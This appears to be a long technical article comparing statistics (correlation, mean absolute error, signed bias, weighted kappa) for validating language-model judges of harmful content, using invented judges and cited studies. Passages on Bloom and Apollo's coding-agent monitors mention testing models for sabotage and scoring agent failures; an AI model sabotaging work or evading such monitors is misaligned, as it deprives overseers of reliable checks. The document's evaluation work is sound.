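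Pooling more ratings is another way to reduce the effect of ties. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), an evaluation of Russian-speaking models, combined scores on different criteria before computing Spearman's rho, partly for this reason and partly because small samples gave erratic results. However, if people generally give higher marks for grammar than for originality, a judge that has learned only this pattern will correlate with their pooled scores even though it can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

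### The three judges again

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Spearman's rho | 0.997 | 0.629 | 0.964 |
| Kendall's tau-b | 0.986 | 0.658 | 0.917 |
| Pearson's r | 0.982 | 0.520 | 0.904 |

Judge A ranks last on exact agreement but first on every correlation, even though it reports twice as much harm as the humans when the cut-off is level 3. Its coefficients are below 1 only because the scale stops at 4, so it gives the same score to responses that people put at levels 3 and 4.

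Judge A's fault is easy to repair. Subtracting one from all its scores would make it match the humans on 90 responses and leave it one level too low on the other ten. No relabelling can repair Judge B, because its zeros mix the ten worst responses with 40 harmless ones. Correlation can therefore be seen as measuring how good a judge could become after recalibration. But somebody has to do the recalibration, and a high coefficient doesn't show whether it is necessary.

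Judge C is a bigger problem for the case for rank order because it fails at choosing which responses to review first, the task that was supposed to suit correlation best. Reviewers with time for ten responses would start with its highest scores. Judge C's highest score is 3, which it gives to the ten responses that people also put at level 3. The reviewers would therefore see none of the ten worst responses, although the judge's rho is 0.964. Only 100 of the 4,950 pairs are in reverse order, but each consists of one of the ten worst responses and one of the ten at level 3. Judge A gives its highest score to 20 responses, including all ten of the worst, so ten picked at random from those would include five of the worst on average. A team building a review queue should count how many of the worst responses reach the part of the queue that people will read.

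Another weakness of Pearson's r on an ordinal scale is that it assumes equal steps between levels. Renaming level 4 as level 10 leaves both rank coefficients unchanged, but lowers r from 0.982 to 0.836 for Judge A, from 0.904 to 0.602 for Judge C, and from 0.520 to 0.063 for Judge B.

### Twelve graders with the same correlation

Real judges can differ in strictness as much as the invented ones. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models grade 977 Portuguese-language practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on its scale of 0 to 1,000. Every model's Pearson correlation with the human marks was between 0.47 and 0.56, so by that measure the models were nearly interchangeable. But their average marks ranged from 30 points above the human average for Llama 3.3 70B (correlation 0.50) to 189 points below it for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (correlation 0.53).

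At a pass mark of 600, such a gap changes many results. Amazon's Nova Lite marked 148 points too low on average, and it failed 56% of all essays when the human marks would have passed them. Sunkavalli then corrected the model's average offset (its signed bias) using 100 essays with human marks. Wrongful fails dropped to 10%, but wrongful passes rose from 1% to 16%. This correction works well for Judge A, but it still left about a quarter of the essays with the wrong result here because Nova Lite's correlation with the human marks was only 0.47.

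*Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses correlation to screen judges before a second test, which checks whether a judge's chance-corrected agreement with individual human raters resembles the raters' agreement with one another. Of 54 judges, 36 reached an r of at least 0.80 with human scores, but nine of those 36 failed the second test.

### Anthropic's validation of Bloom

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from Anthropic that tests models for a behaviour the user specifies, such as sabotage or encouraging a user's delusions. Bloom generates scenarios, runs the model through them, and has a judge score each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears.

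To check the judge, the team hand-labelled 40 transcripts, which covered 12 behaviours and came from across the range of scores. Eleven models (12 according to an appendix) then judged the same transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the human labels, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that these two probably did best partly because the team had refined the judging prompts by studying those models' mistakes.

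With only 40 transcripts, these correlations are quite uncertain. Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], converts a correlation to a value with a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For r = 0.86 and n = 40, z is 1.29 ± 0.32, which converts back to an approximate 95% interval of 0.75 to 0.92. The same calculation for Sonnet 4.5 gives an interval of 0.57 to 0.86. Picking transcripts from across the whole range also tends to raise the correlation above what a typical batch would give, since most batches contain fewer extreme cases.

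A more basic difficulty is that a rank correlation can't validate Bloom's headline result, the elicitation rate, which is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. If a judge scored every transcript two points lower than human raters did, the transcripts that humans scored 7 or 8 would no longer count towards the rate, but the rank order would stay almost the same.

A judge can also get the comparison between models wrong. Suppose people give all 100 of model X's transcripts a 6, and give model Y a 9 on 20 transcripts and a 1 on the other 80. If the rate is the share of transcripts scoring 7 or higher, X's rate is 0% and Y's is 20%. A judge that adds one point to every score has a Spearman correlation of 1 with the humans, but it raises X's rate to 100% and leaves Y's at 20%.

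Gupta and colleagues considered correlation insufficient because they often use thresholds, and so care more about calibration at the extremes than about matching the whole distribution. They also sorted the scores into low (1 to 3), medium (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10) bands, and found that Opus 4.1 and the human labels agreed most consistently in the low and high bands. They found no systematic error in the few cases where one score was low and the other high.

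This is a much better match for the headline result, since the high band starts at the threshold. It doesn't settle the matter, because agreement was weaker in the medium band, and the difference between a 6 and a 7 decides whether a transcript counts. In a sample of 40, each transcript that crosses the threshold moves the rate by 2.5 percentage points. The direct check would compare the judge's rate with the human rate on a larger set of the same transcripts. Bloom's other validation supports the more modest claim that the rate responds to large differences. For nine out of ten odd behaviours, Bloom gave clearly higher scores to models instructed to show the behaviour than to the same models without the instruction.

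### Ranking responses and ranking models

Correlations across single responses can differ widely from correlations across whole models, even on the same data. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had people and a panel of three judge models rate 300 responses from 25 models on five traits. Across single responses, the Pearson correlation between human and judge ratings ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness (caution and readiness to refuse). Averaging each model's scores first gave correlations of 0.38 to 0.78 across the 25 models, with the same two traits at the ends.

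Averaging helps because much of the disagreement on a single response is noise, some of it from Contreras's human raters, who often disagreed with one another. If such errors are independent, averaging over k responses divides their variance by k and leaves the real differences between models intact. The exact figures deserve some caution because Contreras chose the 300 responses partly by their judge scores, to cover low, middle and high values, which widens the range and tends to raise the correlations. When he used the judges' averages over all 2,500 responses instead, the correlations between models ranged from 0.25 to 0.63.

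Which correlation to report depends on the claim. A claim that one model is more guarded than another rests on model averages, so it needs the correlation across models. Using a judge's scores to select individual transcripts for review, or as a training signal for each response, relies on the correlation across responses. A correlation of 0.78 between model averages would be no evidence that a judge can do either.

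*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) used three language models as judges to score the social harm in 11 models' responses to 901 prompts. For each of the 11 models, it used Kendall's tau to measure how similarly each pair of judges ranked the prompts by harm. The average tau ranged from 0.46, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 on factual reliability, to 0.70, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on bias. If there were no ties, these values would mean that two judges ordered between 73% and 85% of the pairs of prompts the same way.

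Abhishek and colleagues also ranked the 11 models by their average risk on the worst 5% of prompts, then repeated the ranking with each judge left out in turn. The new rankings had a tau of 0.89 or 1.0 with the original, so at most three of the 55 pairs of models changed order. Every reduced panel kept two of the three original judges, which makes high agreement easier to reach. Neither comparison included human ratings, and three judges can agree on an order that people would dispute.

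Averaging doesn't remove an error that a judge makes consistently for or against one model. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, gave five judges 4,000 pairs of chatbot responses on which users had already voted for the better one. The votes concern preference, not harm, but the statistical question is the same. On single pairs, the judges' chance-corrected agreement with the voters was only 0.05 to 0.30. Han and Kim then ranked the nine chatbots by each judge's verdicts. Kendall's tau between these rankings and the ranking from human votes ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, with a median of 0.67, below the 0.8 they had predicted.

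Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite both scored 0.89, so a ranking of models can be good despite a lot of disagreement about single responses. GPT-6 Luna scored only 0.17, and a shortage of data doesn't seem to explain the low score. In 16 of 23 comparisons between two chatbots, samples of up to 100 of Luna's verdicts did not reliably identify the chatbot that people preferred.

Tests on single responses are also a poor guide to which judge will rank models well. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) reports that the order of judges from best to worst changed substantially when the researchers scored them on system rankings instead of single responses, even though both scores were based on the same human judgments.

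A high correlation between rankings of models can be too easy to obtain. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), on the evaluation of search systems, warns that adding more systems of widely varying quality inflates the coefficient, while practitioners usually want to compare a few strong ones. If a judge separated five clearly safe models from five clearly dangerous ones but ordered each group at random, its tau would average 0.56, yet its ranking would not help a developer choose among the five safe models.

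## The case for distance in levels: mean absolute error and signed bias

Suppose a team sends every response at level 3 or above to human reviewers, and learns that its judge is off by 0.4 levels on average. This error is in the units of the team's own rubric, so the people who chose the cut-off can decide whether it is acceptable. An agreement coefficient of 0.77 is harder to use because someone has to explain what 0 and 1 mean, and even then the coefficient doesn't show whether the judge scores too high or too low.

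Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, made this argument to doctors. They compared two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out. Readings from 17 people had a Pearson correlation of 0.94, yet the smaller meter could read 80 litres per minute below the larger one or 76 above it. A gap of that size was unacceptable for clinical use, and the correlation did not show it. They wrote that how large a gap to tolerate is a matter of judgment, which researchers should ideally settle before collecting the data.

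Mean absolute error equals the sum of the judge's error rates at every cut-off between levels. Dividing it by the number of cut-offs therefore gives the chance that the judge puts a response on the wrong side of a cut-off picked at random. A scale from 0 to 4 has four cut-offs, so a mean absolute error of 0.4 levels means a 10% chance. This reading assumes that each cut-off matters equally, but it doesn't require equal steps between levels.

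### Six measures

For human scores h, judge scores j and n responses, the main measures are:

- Mean absolute error (MAE) = Σ|j − h| / n. This is the average distance in levels, whatever its direction.
- Signed bias = Σ(j − h) / n. It is positive when the judge scores too high on average. Errors in opposite directions cancel.
- Root mean squared error (RMSE) = √[Σ(j − h)² / n]. Squaring makes one miss by four levels count as much as 16 misses by one level.
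- Agreement within one level is the share of responses on which judge and human differ by one level or less.
- Limits of agreement = signed bias ± 2s, where s is the standard deviation of the differences j − h. If the differences follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them fall between the limits.
- Level-averaged MAE is the plain average of the MAEs for each human level, so a rare level counts as much as a common one. Baccianella, Esuli and Sebastiani (2009), in *Evaluation Measures for Ordinal Regression*, proposed it.

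| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Signed bias | +0.90 | −0.40 | −0.20 |
| RMSE | 0.95 | 1.26 | 0.63 |
| Within one level | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Limits of agreement | +0.3 to +1.5 | −2.8 to +2.0 | −1.4 to +1.0 |
| Level-averaged MAE | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Judge C, which scores the ten worst responses as moderate, ranks at least as high on every measure as Judge B, which scores them as harmless. Judge A's rank depends on the measure. Its 90 one-level misses add up to 90 levels of error, against 40 for Judge B, so A ranks last on MAE. Squaring the errors leaves A's total at 90 but raises B's to 160, so A ranks ahead of B on RMSE. If each of the five human levels counts equally, A and B tie, because A is one level off at four of them and B is four levels off at one. A ranks first on agreement within one level because it never misses by more than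 that.

The usual argument for squaring is that small misses may not be errors, since two people might give the same product review neighbouring ratings. Baccianella and colleagues attribute this argument to *Evaluation Methods for Ordinal Classification* (Gaudette and Japkowicz, 2009). In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), annotators rated chatbot responses on a five-point harm scale, and when they disagreed, it was most often by one step. Such disagreements are a good reason to penalise one-level misses lightly, but they don't explain why a four-level miss should count exactly 16 times as much as a one-level miss.

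RMSE also shows how much of the error is a constant offset, because its square equals the squared bias plus s². For Judge A, the squared bias is 0.81 of the squared RMSE of 0.90, which is why recalibration works so well on it. For Judge B, it is only 0.16 of 1.60. Adding 0.4 to all of B's scores would bring its bias to zero but make all 100 scores wrong and raise the MAE from 0.40 to 0.72.

Real judges usually have both kinds of error. Across Sunkavalli's essay graders, subtracting the offset cut the average RMSE from 191 to 160 points. The remaining error came from disagreements about particular essays. Estimating the offset from ten essays instead of 100 still lowered the average RMSE to 167.

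### Reading bias and MAE together

The direction of the errors can matter more than their size. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) had two small open-weight models score the quality of 300 responses from 0 to 100, and compared their scores with the average of nine human raters. LLaMA-3-8B had a signed bias of +23.04 and an MAE of 27.71. Qwen2.5-7B had a bias of +9.54 and an MAE of 18.64.

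The share of total error that comes from scoring too high is (MAE + bias) / (2 × MAE). This share is 92% for LLaMA and 76% for Qwen. Higher scores meant better responses on this scale, so both judges were too generous. On a severity scale, the same positive bias would make them too strict.

Running LLaMA again and averaging its scores wouldn't have corrected its errors, because for 97.3% of the responses, all three runs gave the same score.

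Tiwari's results by topic also show that a model's scores can be closer to human scores without matching their order better. Qwen's lowest MAE was on instruction following, at 16.39, but its correlation with the human scores there was only 0.154. On factual questions its MAE was higher, at 19.46, but so was its correlation, at 0.678.

A judge can have a bias near zero and still score individual items inaccurately. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten language models as judges under various prompts and rating scales, and converted all the scores to a scale of 1 to 7. When the judges rated how positive or negative a sentence was, their biases averaged 0.07 points, ignoring direction. TextBlob, an older program based on word lists, had a bias of 0.02 but made larger errors than the judges on individual sentences. On toxicity, the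 judges' biases averaged 0.16 points, but 83% of the 120 combinations of model, prompt and scale had an MAE above 0.5.

The choice of scale can create a bias. Judges that rated toxicity from −3 to 3 scored it 0.31 points too high on average after conversion, probably because they used zero for "neutral" rather than for the midpoint between harmless and very toxic.

Bias can also change along the scale. Sunkavalli's judges marked the weakest fifth of the essays 62 points too high on average and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. Part of this pattern is an artefact, because the essays with the highest human marks include some that the human markers overrated, and a second opinion on those will tend to be lower. Sunkavalli therefore took four other sets of essays, each scored by two trained markers, grouped the essays by the first marker's score and compared the judges' scores with the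 second marker's. The pattern was clear in two sets, absent in one and reversed in the other.

Compression would be a serious fault in a harm judge. *StereoTales* (2026), which compares people's and language models' ratings of how harmful stereotypes are, finds that individual models avoid the top rating of 5. A judge that avoids the top level and also scores mild responses too high could have an overall bias of zero. Signed bias at each human level would show both errors, but some of the apparent underscoring at the top might come from error in the human scores. Bland and Altman address this artefact by plotting each difference against the average of the two scores.

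### Limits of agreement on a short scale

Limits of agreement work less well on a five-level scale than for readings from a breathing meter. All ten of Judge B's errors are four levels too low (−4), but its limits run from −2.8 to +2.0. These limits exclude every error it made and suggest that it sometimes scores two levels too high, which it never does.

The problem is the assumption that the differences are normally distributed, since 90 of B's differences are zero and the other ten are all −4. Bland and Altman warned that this assumption may fail when the differences are skewed or have long tails, and advised checking them with a histogram. The *Bland-Altman plot* manual page for the statistics program MedCalc describes an alternative that uses quantiles and doesn't assume normality. The middle 95% of the differences run from 0 to +1 for Judge A, from −4 to 0 for Judge B and from −2 to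 0 for Judge C. These ranges describe the judges accurately, but with so few possible differences, a team could simply count how often each one occurs.

### Choosing a monitor for coding agents

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, compares monitors by both order and distance. In its *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (July 2026), 16 language models scored 2,904 records of coding agents at work, using a severity scale from 1 to 10. Apollo uses Spearman correlation for cases where someone wants to find the worst 50 records, and MAE for cases where every score above 8 triggers a review.

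The best model depends on the metric. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest Spearman correlation (0.90), and GPT-5.5 had the lowest MAE (0.90 levels). The two were nearly tied on MAE, so this difference in ranking is weak evidence that the choice of metric matters much among the strongest models. Averaging the two models' scores gave a better correlation (0.91) and MAE (0.85 levels) than either model alone. Averaging repeated runs of a single model barely improved MAE in most cases.

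These errors measure how far a judge's scores are from reference scores set by other models. Apollo had inserted a failure into each record, and a group of models that had been told what the failure was settled on the reference score through several rounds of review. Apollo's staff adjusted this process until they agreed with its results in 99 of 100 cases they checked by hand. That agreement is reassuring, but a judge that shares the reference models' biases would still look more accurate than it is.

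The overall MAE is also a poor measure of accuracy on the most severe cases. Only 45 of the records had a reference score of 10, so a judge that scored all of them five levels too low would add less than 0.08 to its MAE.

Comparing MAEs across scales also takes some care. Judge A's MAE of 0.90 is nearly a quarter of the range on a scale from 0 to 4, but the same error is only a tenth of the range on Apollo's scale.

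### A judge that always answers 0

The main objection to MAE is that it doesn't correct for the score a judge could get by guessing. Suppose that of 100 responses, 94 are at level 0, two at level 1, two at level 2, one at level 3 and one at level 4. A judge that always answers 0 has an MAE of 0.13, which looks excellent, even though it misses all six responses above level 0. Judge A would have an MAE of 0.99 on the same responses, although its scores would put them in almost perfect order.

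*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) studied jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a chatbot to answer prohibited requests. It compared nine automated graders with human ratings of 1,361 responses. It converted the five-level human scale to a range from 0 to 1, so adjacent levels are 0.25 apart.

OpenAI's moderation service had an MAE of 0.197, slightly better than the 0.205 for PAIR, a prompt that has a language model rate each response. On the responses that people scored above zero, the moderation service's MAE was 0.761, or about three levels, while PAIR's was 0.224. The moderation service did well overall mainly by rating responses harmless. Its two MAEs imply that people scored at most 26% of the responses above zero.

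Level-averaged MAE deals with this problem. On a five-level scale, always answering 0 scores 2.0 whatever the mix of responses, and always answering the middle level, the best constant answer, scores 1.2. Baccianella and colleagues showed the difference with hotel reviews. Giving every review the same rating for value had an MAE of 0.756, lower than the 0.847 of a system they had trained for the task. After averaging over levels, the trained system had the lower error, at 1.085 against 1.200.

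Level averaging makes MAE less stable when a level has few responses. In the sample with one response at level 4, that response determines a fifth of the result, so the judge's score for it alone can move the level-averaged MAE by as much as 0.8. Unlike ordinary MAE, the level-averaged version also doesn't estimate how far off the judge will be on a typical response.

A simpler precaution is to report the MAE of the best constant answer next to the judge's. For plain MAE, the best constant is the median human level. In the main invented data set, the median is level 1, and always answering 1 gives an MAE of 1.10, so Judge A's 0.90 is not much of an improvement.

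MAE can also penalize errors that change no decision. Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, tested Souly and colleagues' scoring rubric on refusals and found an MAE of about 0.30 on the 0 to 1 scale, because the rubric gave refusals some credit. But they counted a response as a successful jailbreak only if it scored above 0.5, so many of those errors may not have affected the success rate. They report F1 as well as MAE.

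### As close as the experts

A low MAE can be hard to interpret even when human raters provide a benchmark. *MATRI* (Jha, Jain et al., 2026) describes a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and newborn care in India. Three maternal-health experts rated 59 of its answers, though not every expert rated every answer. The team compared their ratings with a language model's on a scale from 1 to 3.

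| | Judge and experts | Experts with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness: QWK | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Correctness: MAE | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Correctness: within half a point | 81% | 78% |
| Communication: QWK | 0.045 | 0.14 |
| Communication: MAE | 0.40 | 0.41 |

On correctness, the judge scored lower than the experts on quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which corrects for chance, but its MAE was almost the same as theirs. Jha and colleagues conclude that the judge's disagreements with the experts were typically small.

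Small errors are easy to achieve on a three-level scale. On communication quality, the judge's MAE matched the experts' even though its QWK was barely above zero. The experts also hardly agreed with one another on that question, so matching their MAE was not much of an achievement.

The two correctness MAEs are not strictly comparable. Jha and colleagues measured the judge against the average of all the experts who rated an answer, but measured each expert against the average of the others. This favours the judge, because the experts' reference is noisier. But the experts rated correctness on four levels, which the team converted to 1, 1.67, 2.33 and 3, so a judge's score of 2 could never exactly match a single expert's.

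*Ask or Answer* (2026), on health misinformation, reports a similar result. Its judge was within half a point of the human average on 87% of responses, with an MAE of 0.23, but their chance-corrected agreement was 0.55. In both studies, comparing the judge's MAE with that of a judge that gave every response the same rating would show how much of the closeness reflects skill.

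## The case for agreement beyond chance: quadratic weighted kappa

Mean absolute error needs a separate baseline, but kappa coefficients include one. They divide the disagreement between judge and humans by the disagreement expected if the judge's scores were shuffled randomly among the responses, then subtract the result from 1. A judge that matches the humans exactly gets 1, and a judge that does no better than its shuffled scores gets 0.

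Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) also accounts for the distance between ratings. Its supporters argue that a useful score should give partial credit for near misses, penalize large misses heavily, and give no credit for the agreement that two unrelated raters with the same rating habits would reach by chance. In *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) preferred QWK to correlation for these reasons when they compared results from 65 studies.

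### From kappa to weighted kappa

Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 for categories that have no order. Its formula is

kappa = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the exact agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. To find Pₑ, multiply the share of responses that people put at each level by the share that the judge put there, and add up the products. People put 20% of the invented responses at level 1 and Judge A, which scores almost everything one level too high, put 40% there, so chance would produce a match at level 1 on 8% of responses. Levels 2, 3 and 4 add 4%, 2% and 2%, and level 0 adds nothing because Judge A never uses it. Pₑ is therefore 16%. Judge A's exact agreement is only 10%, so its kappa is (0.10 − 0.16) / 0.84, or −0.07.

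Safety researchers often use this version for yes-or-no criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (2026) tested LLM judges on chatbot responses to users showing signs of psychosis, using seven criteria that included whether a response validated a delusion. The researchers chose kappa over F1 because they expected "no" verdicts to be much more common than "yes". Kappa with the human consensus was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi.

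Like exact agreement, plain kappa ignores the size of a miss. Cohen's weighted kappa, from 1968, gives each cell of the confusion matrix a weight for how bad that disagreement is:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed counts × weights, summed) / (expected counts × weights, summed)

QWK uses the weights (i − j)² / (K − 1)², where i is the human's level, j is the judge's level and K is the number of levels. On a five-level scale, misses by one, two, three and four levels have weights of 1/16, 4/16, 9/16 and 1. The main alternative is linear weights, |i − j| / (K − 1), which are 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1 for the same misses. Some papers subtract these values from 1 so that the weights measure agreement rather than disagreement, but the coefficient is the same.

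### Judge A step by step

Judge A's scores are off by one level on 90 responses, so its observed total is 90 × 1/16, or 5.625. The expected table shows how many responses would be in each cell if the judge's scores were unrelated to the human scores. Each expected count is the row total times the column total, divided by 100.

| Human level | Judge 0 | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judge 4 | Total |
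|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 40 |
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| 2 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 0 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 100 |

The top row contributes 16 × 1/16 + 8 × 4/16 + 8 × 9/16 + 8 × 1 = 15.5. The other rows contribute 3.5, 1.75, 1.25 and 2.875, for a total of 24.875. QWK is 1 − 5.625 / 24.875, or 0.774. Judge A's squared error is a little under a quarter of what its scores would produce if shuffled.

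### The short form

The tables aren't necessary. As Vaughn and Justice (2015), in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa*, show, (K − 1)² appears in both sums and cancels, which leaves the mean squared error (MSE) on top. Underneath is the average squared difference between a human score and an unrelated judge score. The variance of the difference between two unrelated quantities is the sum of their variances, and the average square of anything is its variance plus its squared mean. Therefore

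QWK = 1 − MSE / [Vₕ + Vⱼ + (h̄ − j̄)²]

where Vₕ and Vⱼ are the variances of the human and judge scores (dividing by n, not n − 1) and h̄ and j̄ are their means.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.90 | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| Variance of human scores | 1.81 | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| Variance of judge scores | 1.36 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Squared difference of means | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
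| Expected squared error | 3.98 | 3.06 | 2.94 |
| QWK | 0.774 | 0.477 | 0.864 |

An equivalent formula puts twice the covariance of the two sets of scores over the same denominator, which makes QWK identical to Lin's concordance correlation coefficient. If a judge gives every response the same score, the covariance is 0, so its QWK is also 0. This fixes the worst failure of mean absolute error, which ranked always answering 0 above Judge A in the sample with 94 harmless responses out of 100. Judge A's QWK on that sample is 0.37, compared with 0 for always answering 0.

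The short form also shows how much an offset lowers QWK. Subtracting one level from all of Judge A's scores would raise its QWK from 0.774 to 0.969, while its Pearson correlation would stay at 0.982.

Like Pearson's r, QWK assumes equal steps between levels. Vaughn and Justice mention the objection to this assumption and set it aside, but it matters for harm. If level 4 counted as 10, Judge A's QWK would be 0.74, Judge C's would drop to 0.36 and Judge B's to 0.04. The same ratings would then make Judge A the best of the three.

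Vaughn and Justice also worked out which predictions maximise QWK. A model that minimises squared error keeps its predictions close to the average when it is unsure. For linear models, the predictions with the highest QWK are these same predictions stretched away from the average until they vary as much as the human scores. If the predictions have a correlation of 0.6 with the human scores, stretching them raises QWK from 0.53 to 0.60 but also raises the mean squared error by a quarter. Tuning a harm judge for QWK will therefore push it to use the ends of the scale about as often as people do. This helps if the judge avoids the top level, but it makes the scores less accurate on average.

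### Linear or quadratic weights

The choice of weights decides how the invented judges rank.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted kappa | −0.07 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Linear weights | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Quadratic weights | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.86 |

Judge C ranks first in every row, though only narrowly in the first. Judge B scores the ten worst responses as harmless, and only quadratic weights rank it below Judge A. Linear weights count a four-level miss as four one-level misses, and quadratic weights count it as 16. Neither ratio comes from the data, so a team that picks one is deciding how many slightly overrated responses are as bad as one catastrophic response scored as harmless.

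In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated how close 20 mechanisms for governing AI systems in use are to deployment, on a scale from 1 (deployable now) to 4 (speculative). A second rater checked seven of them. The raters agreed on five and were one level apart on the other two. Kappa was 0.53 unweighted, 0.63 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights. Ansari reported all three values, but had committed to quadratic weights before comparing any ratings, so they weren't chosen afterwards for giving the highest kappa.

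Each rater scored only seven mechanisms, and Ansari points out that agreement on one more would have raised QWK to 0.87. The published numbers fit ratings of 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 from Ansari and 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 from the second rater. If both had rated the last mechanism 4 instead of 3, QWK would also have risen to 0.87, even though they would have disagreed exactly as much as before.

Weighted values are usually higher than unweighted ones because most disagreements are small. In *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026), a language model and two researchers rated comments on computer code from 1 to 10. Unweighted kappas were 0.85 for relevance, 0.76 for conciseness and 0.64 for clarity, and the quadratic weighted kappas were substantially higher. The increase indicates only that the judge's misses were mostly small. Weighting lowers Judge B's coefficient from 0.86 to 0.48 because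 all its misses are large. Reporting both versions is an easy way to tell these cases apart.

### How essay scoring made QWK a standard

Essay graders often differ by one mark and seldom by many, so a coefficient that penalizes small gaps lightly suits essay scoring. QWK was the main metric in an essay-scoring competition on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, and Vaughn and Justice list two more Kaggle contests that used it, one on detecting eye disease. Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena (2023) report in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric* that the framework Williamson, Xi and Breyer proposed in 2012 requires a QWK of at least 0.70 between automated and human scores before a system can work alongside human graders.

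Setting the threshold for acceptable agreement in advance at least prevents researchers from interpreting the result generously afterwards. Italy's research evaluation agency used weighted kappas to justify combining peer review with citation-based grades, and described the agreement as more than adequate. In *Do they agree?*, Baccini and De Nicolao (2016) judged the agreement fair at best from the same coefficients, which ranged from 0.09 to 0.42 outside economics and statistics.

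Language models have had mixed results against the essay-scoring standard. Li and colleagues gathered studies from January 2022 to August 2025 and recorded QWK for 38 of them. The values ranged from 0.00 to 0.97, with most above 0.30 but many below 0.70. One study reported values from 0.03 to 0.59, depending on the model, prompt and data set.

Li and colleagues didn't calculate an average, because some studies reported only their best result and others a full range. They concluded that the evidence doesn't yet support using language models to score essays. We can infer little about current models from this evidence, since most of the studies used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. But it does show that a QWK from one prompt and one data set is weak evidence of how the same model will perform with other prompts or data sets.

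Researchers have since applied QWK to ratings of harmful content. *Rating the Raters* (2026) had people and language models answer ten questions about online comments, such as how insulting or dehumanising each one was. The average QWK between the models and the median human answer ranged from 0.70, on whether a comment was hate speech, to 0.92, on how respectful it was.

### Disputes over the chance correction

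Yannakoudakis and Cummins (2015), in *Evaluating the performance of Automated Text Scoring systems*, agree that a scoring system should match human scores and not just their order, but they recommend against using any form of kappa.

Yannakoudakis and Cummins give an example with 100 essays, of which human graders pass 80. System 1 passes only 20, all of which the graders also pass, and agrees with them on 40% of the essays. System 2 passes 75, of which the graders pass 60, and agrees with them on 65%. Yet System 1's kappa is 0.12 and System 2's is 0. They see this as perverse, since System 2 agrees with the graders more often and passes about as many essays as they do.

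Of the essays that System 2 passes, 80% deserve to pass, and so do 80% of the essays it fails. Its verdicts carry no information about quality, so a kappa of 0 is correct. System 1 is far too harsh, but the essays it passes are more likely to deserve it than the essays it fails. A school that had to use one system unchanged would still make fewer mistakes with System 2, which is a good reason to report accuracy as well.

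In simulations, Yannakoudakis and Cummins held the size of the errors constant and found that kappa was higher for systems whose scores were distributed differently from the human ones. The short form shows how this can happen. A difference between the means increases the expected error in the denominator, so if two judges have the same mean squared error and the same variance, the one with the larger offset gets the higher QWK. This is a problem when comparing judges with equal errors. But adding an offset to a judge's scores also increases its error, and this always lowers QWK overall if the scores have any positive correlation with the human ones.

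They also object that kappa implausibly assumes raters guess at random on every item, using levels in fixed proportions. Real graders rarely guess, if at all. But the formula doesn't need that assumption, because the expected error is exactly the average error over all possible shuffles of the judge's scores. It is reasonable to ask how much better the judge's actual scores are than shuffled ones.

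Yannakoudakis and Cummins recommend Gwet's AC coefficient with quadratic weights as a replacement. AC assumes that raters guess only on hard items, and it subtracts less for chance when most scores are at one level. Their second choice is the Brennan-Prediger coefficient, which assumes that raters scoring by chance would use every level equally often. *Exposía* (2026), a study of feedback on academic writing, reports quadratic weighted agreement with no chance correction, because corrected coefficients can mislead when scores are heavily skewed. The last column of this table shows a judge that scores all 100 invented responses as 0.

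| Quadratic weights throughout | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Always 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chance correction | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Gwet's AC | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
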